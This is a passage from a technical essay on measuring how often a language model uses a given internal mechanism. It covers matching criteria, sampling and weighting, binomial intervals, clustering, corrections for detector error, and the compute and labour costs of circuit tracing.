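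With an overlap threshold of 0.60, each position from 1 to 7 matches the next, but position 1 doesn't match position 8. If a chain of matches is enough, all eight positions share one mechanism. If every pair must match, there are at least two mechanisms, and the data don't show where to divide them. Sorting prompts into classes requires a relation that is symmetric (if A matches B, B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, A matches C). Transfer that works in only one direction violates symmetry, and the gradual change in overlap across positions violates transitivity.

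The same experiment shows how much this can affect a rate. Suppose an equal number of prompts ask about each position, and we count a position if a reference circuit comes within a fixed margin of that position's own circuit. Rai and colleagues' transfer scores then give these rates:

| Reference circuit | Margin of 0.10 | Margin of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 25% (2 of 8) | 75% (6 of 8) |
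| Eighth position | 88% (7 of 8) | 100% (8 of 8) |

The model and the prompts are the same in all four cells. A researcher who happened to trace a question about the first item could report that the mechanism is uncommon, while one who traced a question about the last item could call it nearly universal. In cases like this, publishing the scores for every position would be more informative than choosing one cutoff.

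Two known algorithms can be partly similar. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that use known algorithms to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 versions of each and compared the models' internal representations. The score is near 1 if a model's representations are no closer to those of another version of its own algorithm than to those of the model it is compared with, and near 0 if they are always closer. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

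Whether two of the sorting models do the same thing therefore depends on whether the question is about sorting in general or a particular way of sorting. The measure compares models rather than prompts, but researchers make the same choice when they describe the mechanism a model uses on a prompt. A mechanism described as "adds two numbers" will be more prevalent than one described as "adds the last digits and estimates the size of the sum separately".

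### One set of prompts, four rates

Suppose a researcher traces a prompt that states the capital of a country and later asks for it. The model uses the country's name to find the earlier statement, then copies the capital. The researcher wants to know how often the model does this on 100 similar prompts. The table shows what the model does on each group of prompts and whether the group would match the traced prompt under each rule.

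| What the model does | Prompts | Shared edges | Shared roles | Transfer | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the statement by name, with the same heads | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds it by name, with backup heads | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds it by name, with heads that store the name differently | 15 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Finds it by its position, through the same edges | 15 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
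| Recalls the capital from memory | 20 | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Measured rate** | **100** | **55%** | **65%** | **85%** | **50%** |

40 prompts match under all four rules, and every prompt matches under at least one. The transfer rule gives the highest rate because the copying circuit would produce the right capital if it ran alone, even on the 20 prompts where the full model recalls the answer from memory. The interchange rate assumes that the researcher copies the activation that identifies the country. Copying an activation near the output, where the answer is already present, could raise the rate to 100%.

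The mechanism's prevalence is 65%, which is how often the model finds the statement by name and copies from it. The 85% is also worth knowing, but it measures how often this circuit would be enough to produce the model's output.

### Experiments that would decide

The most useful experiments make the competing mechanisms produce different answers. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, did this for lists of objects in boxes. Suppose the original prompt asks about an object in box D. Its list begins with box B, and it puts a hat in box C. A second prompt begins with a hat in box A and asks where the hat is. The researchers copy an activation from the second run into the first and check which box the model names:

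- **Box B:** the activation carried the position of the item ("first in the list"), so the mechanism is *positional*.
- **Box C:** it carried the identity of the item ("hat"), so the mechanism is *lexical*.
- **Box A:** it pointed directly to the answer, so the mechanism is *reflexive*.
- **Box D:** the copied activation had no effect.

They ran this test on 1,000 prompts for each of 29 tasks in 22 models. Among prompts with one of the first three labels, the positional share ranged from 22% in Gemma-4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B. These figures are close to a real prevalence because each prompt is labeled by what the copied information does rather than by which edges carried it.

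But the denominator leaves out unlabelled prompts. In one small model, 17.6% of prompts were labelled positional, and 24.1% produced an answer that fitted none of the mechanisms. The positional share is 23% of the labelled prompts, but it could be from about 18% to 42% of all prompts, depending on how many of the unlabelled ones also used the positional mechanism. The test also assigns one label per prompt, even if the model combines several kinds of information.

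Running the same test separately for each of the eight list positions would help explain the gradual fall in overlap in Qwen2.5-7B. If the mix of positional and lexical labels changed steadily along the list, the fall would probably come from a changing mixture of distinct mechanisms. If the mix stayed the same, a single set of mechanisms with position-specific parts would be more likely.

In a one-way pair, the circuit for variant A works on variant B, but not the reverse. To test whether A's mechanism includes B's, researchers could remove the edges found only in B's circuit from the intact model, then run it on both variants' prompts. If A's mechanism does include B's, accuracy on B should hold. If B has its own mechanism, accuracy on B should fall, and it should fall much less on A. Backup routes could hide the effect, so a drop would be more informative than no drop. Extracting each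 circuit several times first, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did, would show whether the one-way result is only a product of one poor circuit.

The prompts with names and letters need a different test, because transfer has already failed in both directions. Researchers could copy an activation between formats from an earlier layer, where the model has identified the repeated person but not yet chosen whom to name. If the model avoids the person represented as repeated in the copied activation, the two circuits probably carry out the same step with different components. If copying works within each format but not between them, the formats at least represent that step differently, and researchers would need to compare the components' roles directly before counting two mechanisms.

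## Sampling prompts and correcting for detection errors

Once researchers have a rule for recognising a mechanism, they can use a detector to label each prompt yes or no. The simplest estimate of prevalence is the share of prompts labelled yes. This estimate can be wrong if the prompts come from the wrong population, are too few or are too similar, if the detector makes mistakes, or if some prompts are left unlabelled. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have methods for all of these problems, and researchers who evaluate language models have recently begun to use them.

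### Templates, natural text and user traffic

Hand-written templates make a detector easy to check, because the researcher knows the right answer and controls every word. If a program fills the slots at random, the rate generalises to other ways of filling the same slots. It would generalise to other wordings only if the templates were a random sample of them, and nobody has a list of wordings to sample from.

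A rate measured on web pages or encyclopedia articles generalises to continuing such documents. Any filter narrows the population the rate describes, as when Patel and colleagues left out Wikipedia sentences where the next word was highly predictable or was a word like "the". Sampling token positions at random gives long articles more weight than sampling one position per article.

User traffic comes closest to what most people mean by "how often does the model do this?", but a sample of it represents one product, one period and the users whose data the researchers may read. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries.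 Kaur points out that these queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection seems to exist.

A mechanism's rate of use in one population of prompts doesn't limit its rate in another unless some assumption links the two populations. Suppose a model uses a mechanism on every Hindi prompt and on no others, and 10% of its traffic is in Hindi. A study with 3,000 English templates would find a rate of zero, but the rate in traffic would be 10%.

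### Weighting a sample to match its target

Researchers can sample some kinds of prompt more heavily than they occur, as long as they undo this afterwards. If the target population contains prompt x with probability D(x) and the sampling scheme selects it with probability Q(x), the prompt gets a weight of w = D(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is:

prevalence = Σ w_i · d_i / Σ w_i

Here d_i is 1 if the detector finds the mechanism on prompt i and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this method importance weighting. Stratified sampling is the special case in which they divide the population into groups and sample each group at its own rate.

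Suppose a log contains 100,000 prompts, of which 2,000 include a sum, and a team wants to know how often the model uses a certain addition mechanism. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include only about 20 with a sum, so the team instead draws 500 prompts with a sum and 500 without. It detects the mechanism on 300 of the prompts with a sum and 5 of those without. That is 30.5% of the sample, but the share is high mainly because the team drew so many prompts with sums. Each sampled prompt with a sum represents 4 prompts in the log, and each one without represents 196, so the weighted estimate is (4 × 300 + 196 × 5)/100,000, or about 2.2%.

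This design gives a much better estimate of the rate among sums, because it uses 500 prompts with sums instead of 20, but it barely improves the overall estimate. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points with either design, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 98,000 prompts without a sum. If the detector had found the mechanism on 10 of the 500 sampled prompts without a sum, instead of 5, the overall estimate would have risen to 3.2%.

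Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that the sampling scheme never selects, such as the Hindi prompts above. It is also limited for prompts built from templates. Nobody knows how often users would type a given template sentence, so researchers can usually reweight only whole variants, such as the two name orders.

### An interval for 97 out of 100

An estimate from a sample also needs an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which for 97 successes in 100 gives 93.7% to 100.3%, even though a rate can't exceed 100%. Such intervals can also contain the true value much less often than 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations and 79.2%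 of the time with 592.

They recommend several alternatives, including the Wilson interval. It contains every rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself instead of from the observed share. For k detections on n prompts, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the interval is:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

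Patel and colleagues found the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts. The formula gives an estimate of 95.3%, with an interval of about 91.5% to 99.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the textbook interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, which includes this set of 100.

The interval treats the 100 prompts as random draws from a larger, imagined population, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls a super-population. Here it can only be a population of two-step questions about capitals, written in the same way and with the same mix of states and countries. Even for that population, the assumption of random draws is questionable, because the set already includes every US state. The interval doesn't cover other two-step questions, requests from real users, or mistakes by the language model that labelled the graphs.

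When a detector finds nothing, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the prevalence p. The probability of no detections on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Zero detections on 1,000 prompts are therefore compatible with a prevalence of up to about 0.3%. By the same rule, a team needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a mechanism at least once when its prevalence is 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication.

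That limit holds only if the detector never misses a real case. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). For 1,000 prompts, a detector that catches a fifth of real cases raises the limit from 0.3% to 1.5%. Detectors can miss many cases in practice. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch of an AI agent's work in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

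### Three thousand prompts that are worth 144

All of these formulas assume independent prompts. Prompts from one template tend to give the same verdict, so the hundredth adds much less information than the first. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction for this that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. For groups of m prompts:

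design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The within-group correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if every template has the same underlying rate, and 1 if the prompts from each template are all yeses or all noes. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and a dataset has 3,000 prompts, 100 from each of 30 templates, the layout Franco and colleagues used for their indirect-object prompts. If a mechanism's overall prevalence is 50%, the templates' own rates would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the 3,000 prompts carry as much information as about 144 independent ones. The margin of error is 8.2 points, compared with 1.8 if all 3,000 were independent.

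Writing more prompts from the same templates hardly increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 prompts per template, the dataset would have 30,000 prompts but an effective sample size of only 149. Spreading the original 3,000 prompts over 300 templates would raise the effective sample size to about 1,070.

Correlations of this size, and much larger ones, occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt, so its 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on maintenance questions generated from rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130 and widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. Miller found that allowing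 for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

The correction, and the figure of 144, apply to claims about other templates of the same kind. If the 30 templates are the whole population of interest, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the narrow interval is about right. Clustering also matters less when researchers compare two models on the same prompts, because each template then affects both models' results.

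If researchers can't estimate ρ reliably, they can resample whole templates and see how much the rate varies. Resampling individual prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did to test how stable circuits are, would keep roughly the same templates in every sample and so miss most of the variation between templates.

The numerator and denominator must also count the same unit. Kaur cites a model card for Claude 2 that reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. A study that samples several completions per prompt and counts a mechanism as used if it appears in any of them would have the same problem.

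### Correcting for false alarms and misses

A larger sample doesn't reduce the detector's own errors. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of prompts with the mechanism that it flags, and its *specificity*, c, is the share of prompts without the mechanism that it leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is π, the expected share of flagged prompts f is the sum of the true detections and the false alarms:

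f = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of prompts and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected estimate of how often the model uses the mechanism is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 prompts, the model would have used the mechanism on about 93. The detector would have caught about 75 of those and added about 45 false alarms.

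The table shows how the estimate changes when 12% of prompts are flagged but the detector's accuracy is different.

| | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity 0.70** | 3.3% | 10.8% | 17.1% |
| **Sensitivity 0.80** | 2.9% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| **Sensitivity 0.90** | 2.5% | 8.2% | 13.3% |

Moving down a column changes the answer by at most a few points, while moving along a row multiplies it about fivefold. Specificity matters more because most prompts don't involve the mechanism, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

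The imbalance grows as the mechanism gets rarer. If the prevalence is 1%, the same detector run on 10,000 prompts flags 80 of the 100 real cases and 495 others, so only 14% of its flags are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that to 17%, whereas a specificity of 0.995 would raise it to 62%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models spot faulty citations, reports that only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct if 2% of citations are faulty.

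Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but without that one false positive it would have been 5.7%. The 2.4% estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about 80% of its variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

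The variance formula shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + π² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)² · c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of prompts in the main study, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of validation prompts with and without the mechanism. When the mechanism is rare, π² is close to 0 and (1 − π)² is close to 1, so errors in estimating the specificity get almost full weight, while errors in estimating the sensitivity have little effect. In the example with 12% flagged, using 1,000 prompts and 100 validation prompts of each kind gives a corrected estimate of 9.3% with a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the margin would be 2.7 points.

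Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They label a small pilot set, then divide the remaining labels between the two kinds of example to make the interval as short as possible. In the example above, labelling 168 prompts without the mechanism and 32 with it would cut the margin from 5.9 points to 5.1 for the same number of labels.

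*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for classifier errors while accounting for clustering. It estimates how often pairs of comments from different reviewers of a paper are similar, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resample whole papers, draw new values for the sensitivity and specificity, and recalculate the corrected rate. The same procedure would work for mechanisms, with templates or conversations in place of papers. The researchers set the estimate to zero if the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, since false alarms alone would produce that many. But the specificity was estimated from 94 pairs, 3 of which the classifier wrongly flagged, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and even if the classifier flagged 6% of pairs, all of them could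 be false alarms.

### Sensitivity without ground truth

Nobody can directly observe whether a language model used a mechanism, so every estimate of a detection method's sensitivity depends on a substitute for the kind of laboratory standard used to check a blood test.

Researchers can build prompts on which the answer should be obvious. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoder features that respond to a name. For each feature, it uses 50 prompts in which that name is the right answer and 200 in which the name doesn't appear, and tries a range of activation thresholds. The paper describes the result as a best case. The positive prompts show that the feature responds when the name is the answer, but not that the model used the feature to choose it. The negative prompts are also easy. Prompts that mention the name but require a different answer would be a harder test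 of specificity, and they are common in real text.

Models with a known mechanism give firmer ground truth. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses small transformers trained on two rules, so the researchers know which rule applies to each prompt and can check which parts of the model that rule depends on. But a detector that works on a small, purpose-built model may miss more uses of a mechanism in a large one. Kaur raises the same concern about reference models in safety testing.

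Researchers can also use a careful intervention as the standard for measuring a cruder detector's sensitivity. That sensitivity is then relative to the intervention's definition of "uses", and cases that both methods miss remain undetected.

Another approach is to use several detectors and estimate the prevalence and the detectors' error rates together. Three detectors produce eight patterns of yes and no, which give seven independent proportions to solve for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the detectors' errors are independent and each detector does better than chance, the equations have a single solution. Two detectors are not enough, because they give only three proportions for five unknowns.

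The assumption that detectors make independent errors is the weak point. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge the same answers ten times each. On the main set of questions, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a standard model assumed independence, its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 settings. Allowing for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the main set. Two detectors that rely on the same transcoder would probably have correlated errors too, because both would miss any feature the transcoder lacks. Their agreement would make both look more sensitive than they are, so the estimated prevalence would be too low.

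If none of these methods is convincing, researchers can report a range of prevalence estimates. With 12% of prompts flagged and a specificity of 0.95, any sensitivity from 0.5 to 1 gives a prevalence between 7.4% and 15.6%. Edwards and colleagues note that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed share. For example, a detector that does better than chance and flags 12% of prompts must have a specificity of at least 0.88, because with a lower specificity it would flag more than 12% at any prevalence.

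### Accuracy that doesn't carry over

The correction also requires the detector to be as accurate on the main sample as it was in validation. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of positives and negatives changes, as long as the detector's errors depend only on the true label. A detector validated on short templates would violate this condition if it missed positives more often in long conversations.

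*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this correction can fail badly. Its denominator, s + c − 1, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When a language model judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by about 11 points. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A claim that one model plans more often than another would therefore require validating the detector separately on each model.

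The validation must also use the same unit as the rate. *Catching One in Five* acknowledges that its sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of *kinds* of defect that the judge recognised, while the correction requires the share of defective turns it recognised.

### Prompts without a verdict

Researchers cannot tell from a failed trace whether the model used the mechanism. Counting failed traces as "no" lowers the estimated rate, and dropping them assumes that the mechanism is as common among them as among the successful traces. Without any assumption about the failures, the range of possible rates is as wide as the share of traces that failed. That range was 75 percentage points for the unreadable graphs in the opening example, but it would be 10 points if a tenth of the traces failed.

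Researchers can estimate the rate better if they know what makes a trace fail. For example, if a sample has 500 short prompts and 500 long ones, 450 of the short prompts and 150 of the long ones might produce a usable trace. If the mechanism appears in 90 traces of each kind, it appears in 20% of the short traces and 60% of the long ones, and the raw rate is 180/600, or 30%. Weighting each trace by one over the success rate for its length restores the balance between short and long prompts and gives 40%. Edwards and colleagues used the same method to account for 19 people who refused the HIV test, with weights based on traits such as age and education, and the correction raised the estimated prevalence only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

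The weights remove the bias only if, among prompts of similar length, tracing failure is unrelated to whether the model uses the mechanism. That is doubtful for mechanisms that make tracing hard, such as those that work through attention.

Researchers can trace the model on prompts it answers incorrectly, but if they choose to leave those prompts out, they measure the rate only among correct answers. To recover the overall rate, they can trace a sample of the wrong answers and average the two rates, weighting each by the share of prompts the model gets right or wrong. Samples balanced between right and wrong answers need the same correction.

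### What to decide before looking

With three thresholds, two definitions of "uses" and two populations, a team could calculate twelve rates from the same experiment. If the team chooses among them after seeing the results, it can easily report the most striking one, even unintentionally. Kaur recommends that evaluators register their categories, sampling plan, smallest rate of interest and decision criteria in advance. For a mechanism, the plan should specify the population, the unit, the criterion for "uses", the threshold, and how to treat failed traces and wrong answers.

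A team can choose the detector's threshold on a pilot set, freeze it, and then measure sensitivity and specificity on new labelled prompts, because the detector will look too accurate on the pilot prompts. The sample should also exclude the prompts that first suggested the mechanism, because the researchers already know that it operates there.

The plan should also specify the number of prompts. A team that expects a rate near 10% and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points needs about 384 independent prompts. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2 between prompts from the same template, the team needs about 1,080 prompts from 108 templates, before any allowance for detection errors.

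A team that fixes one rate as its main result can still publish the other eleven. If all twelve fall between 8% and 11%, the team's choices hardly mattered, but if they range from 5% to 60%, readers need to know which choice is responsible. Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar check for circuits, where researchers vary their settings and disclose any mechanism that appears under only one combination.

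## Costs, and combining cheap with expensive measurements

To estimate a rate from 1,000 prompts, a team may have to train a replacement model, compute a trace for each prompt, interpret the traces, and validate them by intervening on the original model. The team trains the replacement only once for each original model, but may have to repeat the other three steps for every prompt.

### Training a replacement model

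Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, they estimate 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long, because the model is wider and deeper and its transcoder has more features and trains on more text.

They give no figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its largest transcoder had six times as many features as the one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and was trained on about five times as many tokens. If Haiku is at least as wide and deep as that Gemma model, these two factors alone imply about 120,000 H100-hours.

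Academic groups can now train smaller cross-layer transcoders themselves. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library, to train one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B. Training took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The activations for the 300 million training tokens would have filled about 20 TB, but compression reduced this to about 4 TB.

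Transcoders that each cover a single layer are another option. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained five sets of these for every layer of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on an H200, the H100's successor. At about 28 hours per set, training is short enough to repeat with a new random seed to check whether a rate changes.

A team can avoid training transcoders by using public ones, as Hanna and Ameisen did, or by tracing raw neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that neurons are a better substitute than researchers usually assume. In the later layers of the models they tested, about half of all feature activations came from features that closely match a single neuron. But neurons did badly on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron and looked at the text that activated each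 most strongly. The feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Neurons could therefore give a reasonable rate for a broad mechanism but miss a narrow one completely.

### Computing the traces

The compute needed for an attribution graph grows with the number of active features, because the program runs a backward pass for each one. Ameisen and colleagues report 235 active features per token for Haiku, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700. They sometimes save time by starting at the output and following only the most influential features.

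Scoring neurons without drawing the connections between them takes much less compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the attribution method RelP, which scores every neuron in one backward pass, while the paper's version of integrated gradients needs ten.

Hanna and Ameisen report that all their experiments take about one day on an H200. A GPU with 40 GB of memory is enough but takes longer, and they recommend 3 TB of disk space. They traced up to 100 couplets in each of five models. If every model reached that limit, the day included 500 couplet graphs as well as their other experiments, so each graph took less than three minutes on average.

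Tracing circuits in larger models can take far more compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed about three H200-hours to trace a single circuit in Gemma 3 27B when studying signs of distress. At that rate, a thousand circuits would take about 3,000 H200-hours.

The five approaches to estimating a rate scale differently with the number of prompts:

| Approach | Paid once | Paid for every prompt |
|---|---|---|
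| Averaging into one circuit | Interpreting the circuit | A few forward and backward passes |
| Tracing each prompt and grouping | Interpreting each group | From one forward pass to many passes, depending on the method |
| Counting active features | Training the autoencoder, labelling the features | One forward pass |
| Combining attribution graphs | Training the transcoder | Up to thousands of backward passes, plus annotation |
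| Intervening on every prompt | Finding a hypothesis and choosing the settings | One or more extra runs of the model |

In small studies that use attribution graphs, training takes most of the compute. Training for Gemma 2 2B took 210 hours. At three minutes per graph, tracing 4,200 graphs would take as long.

### Interpretation and validation

A researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph by hand. Patel and colleagues paid about $0.05 to have a language model annotate a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features, and about $0.60 for a denser graph of around 585.

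On automated tests, machine-made labels are about as good as human ones. On the 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues used to compare them, a language model picked the right feature from ten candidates 66.6% of the time for human supernodes and 80.8% for machine-made ones of similar size. Arora and colleagues tested how well another model could use a label to predict what activates a cluster of neurons and what the cluster promotes. Predictions from human and machine labels correlated about equally well with the true inputs (0.779 and 0.774), and machine labels did better on outputs (0.812, against 0.648 for human labels).

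Arora and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the quality of the machine's labels, because their pipeline writes several labels for each cluster and keeps the one that scores best on this same test. Neither test measures whether a label describes the mechanism a researcher wants to count.

Lindsey and colleagues report that validation can take longer than annotation. Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention at many layers and report the layer with the largest effect. Trying 20 layers on each of 1,000 prompts takes 20,000 runs, and picking the best of 20 results for each prompt makes a chance success more likely. A team that wants a rate could choose the layer on a pilot set and keep it fixed, which would mean fewer runs and a lower risk of false positives.

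### A budget for 1,000 graphs

The costs in the table are for a small open model with a released transcoder, at $3 per GPU-hour and $50 per hour of a researcher's time. Both prices are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Cost | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $0 | $0 |
| Computing the graphs (50 GPU-hours) | $150 | $150 |
| Annotating them | $50,000–$100,000 | $50–$600 |
| **Total before validation** | **about $50,000–$100,000** | **$200–$750** |

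The manual version takes 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or 25 to 50 weeks of full-time work. If the team has to train its own transcoder, that adds about $400 to $630 to either column for a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 9B, it adds about $11,500, which makes training by far the largest item in the automated budget.

With a released transcoder, the largest cost is now checking the results. If researchers annotated 200 of the 1,000 graphs by hand to measure how often the machine was right, the work would take 200 to 400 hours and cost $10,000 to $20,000. That is at least 13 times the cost of computing and annotating all 1,000 graphs by machine. How much a team can learn from the few graphs it checks therefore matters more than how many it can produce.

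### One trace, many prompts

The design that takes the least compute is to trace one prompt and then look for the same features on many others. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small and the Greater-Than task. It builds one attribution graph, for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selects the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. It then measures them on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years, which takes one forward pass per version.

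One of the features contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. The researchers had found it on a prompt about 1711, and they suspect that many similar features cover other years. Counting the prompts on which this feature contributes would give a rate of about 9%, even if the model compares the years in much the same way on every prompt. Tracing a few more prompts with randomly chosen years would have revealed the problem, and researchers can also use such traces to correct the count.

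### Correcting a cheap count with a few traces

In a *two-stage design*, researchers run a cheap detector on all N prompts and trace a random subset of n. Let f be 1 if the detector flags a prompt and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the trace shows the mechanism and 0 if not. The estimate is the cheap rate plus the average difference between trace and detector:

estimate = mean of f over all N prompts + mean of (y − f) over the n traced prompts

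Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For a simple average like this one, it is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Its standard error is:

standard error = √[variance of (y − f)/n + variance of f/N]

Suppose the detector flags 12% of 10,000 prompts. The team traces 200 of them at random, and the detector's result differs from the trace on 6 (3%), all false alarms. The average difference is −3 percentage points, so the estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%. The variance of the difference is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, and the variance of f is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The standard error is therefore √(0.0291/200 + 0.1056/10,000), or about 1.25 percentage points.

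If the team used only the traces, it would still estimate 9%, but with a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/200), or 2.0 points. The team would need about 525 traces to match the two-stage result. The detector saves 325 traces, which would take 325 to 650 hours by hand.

The traced prompts come from the population the team wants to describe, so this correction doesn't have to assume that the detector's accuracy carries over from a separate validation set, as the Rogan–Gladen formula does when used with one. But the traced subset has to stay random. If only 50 of the 200 traces are readable and the team drops the rest, the correction applies only to prompts with readable graphs.

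### When the detector stops helping

Now suppose the detector disagrees with the trace on 20 of the 200 prompts (10%), with 13 false alarms and 7 misses. The average difference is still −3 points and the estimate 9%, but the variance of the difference rises to about 0.099. The standard error becomes 2.25 points, compared with 2.0 from the traces alone, so the team would have done better to ignore the detector.

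Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the detector a weight λ:

estimate = mean of y over the traced prompts + λ × (mean of f over all prompts − mean of f over the traced prompts)

Setting λ = 1 gives the two-stage estimate above, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate that uses only the traces. The best λ depends on how closely f and y agree, and researchers can estimate it from the traced prompts. It is about 0.74 in the first example and about 0.41 in the second.

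| Disagreement | Traces alone | Two-stage, λ = 1 | Two-stage, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0 points | 1.25 points | 1.1 points |
| 10% | 2.0 points | 2.25 points | 1.8 points |

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe the tuned version as essentially never worse than using the labelled data alone. But their theory is for large samples, and with very few traces the estimate of the weight will be poor.

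Rare mechanisms need a much more accurate detector. With λ = 1, the gain disappears once the variance of the difference between y and the detector's output is about as large as the variance of y. For a mechanism with a prevalence of 9%, this happens when the detector is wrong on about 8% of prompts. At a prevalence of 1%, a detector that is wrong on just 1% of prompts gives no gain.

The standard error can also be misleadingly small when the detector does very well on the traced prompts. If the detector agreed with all 200 traces, the formula would give a standard error of only about 0.3 points. By the rule of three, the detector could still be wrong on up to 1.5% of prompts, so the team should report an interval that allows for this.

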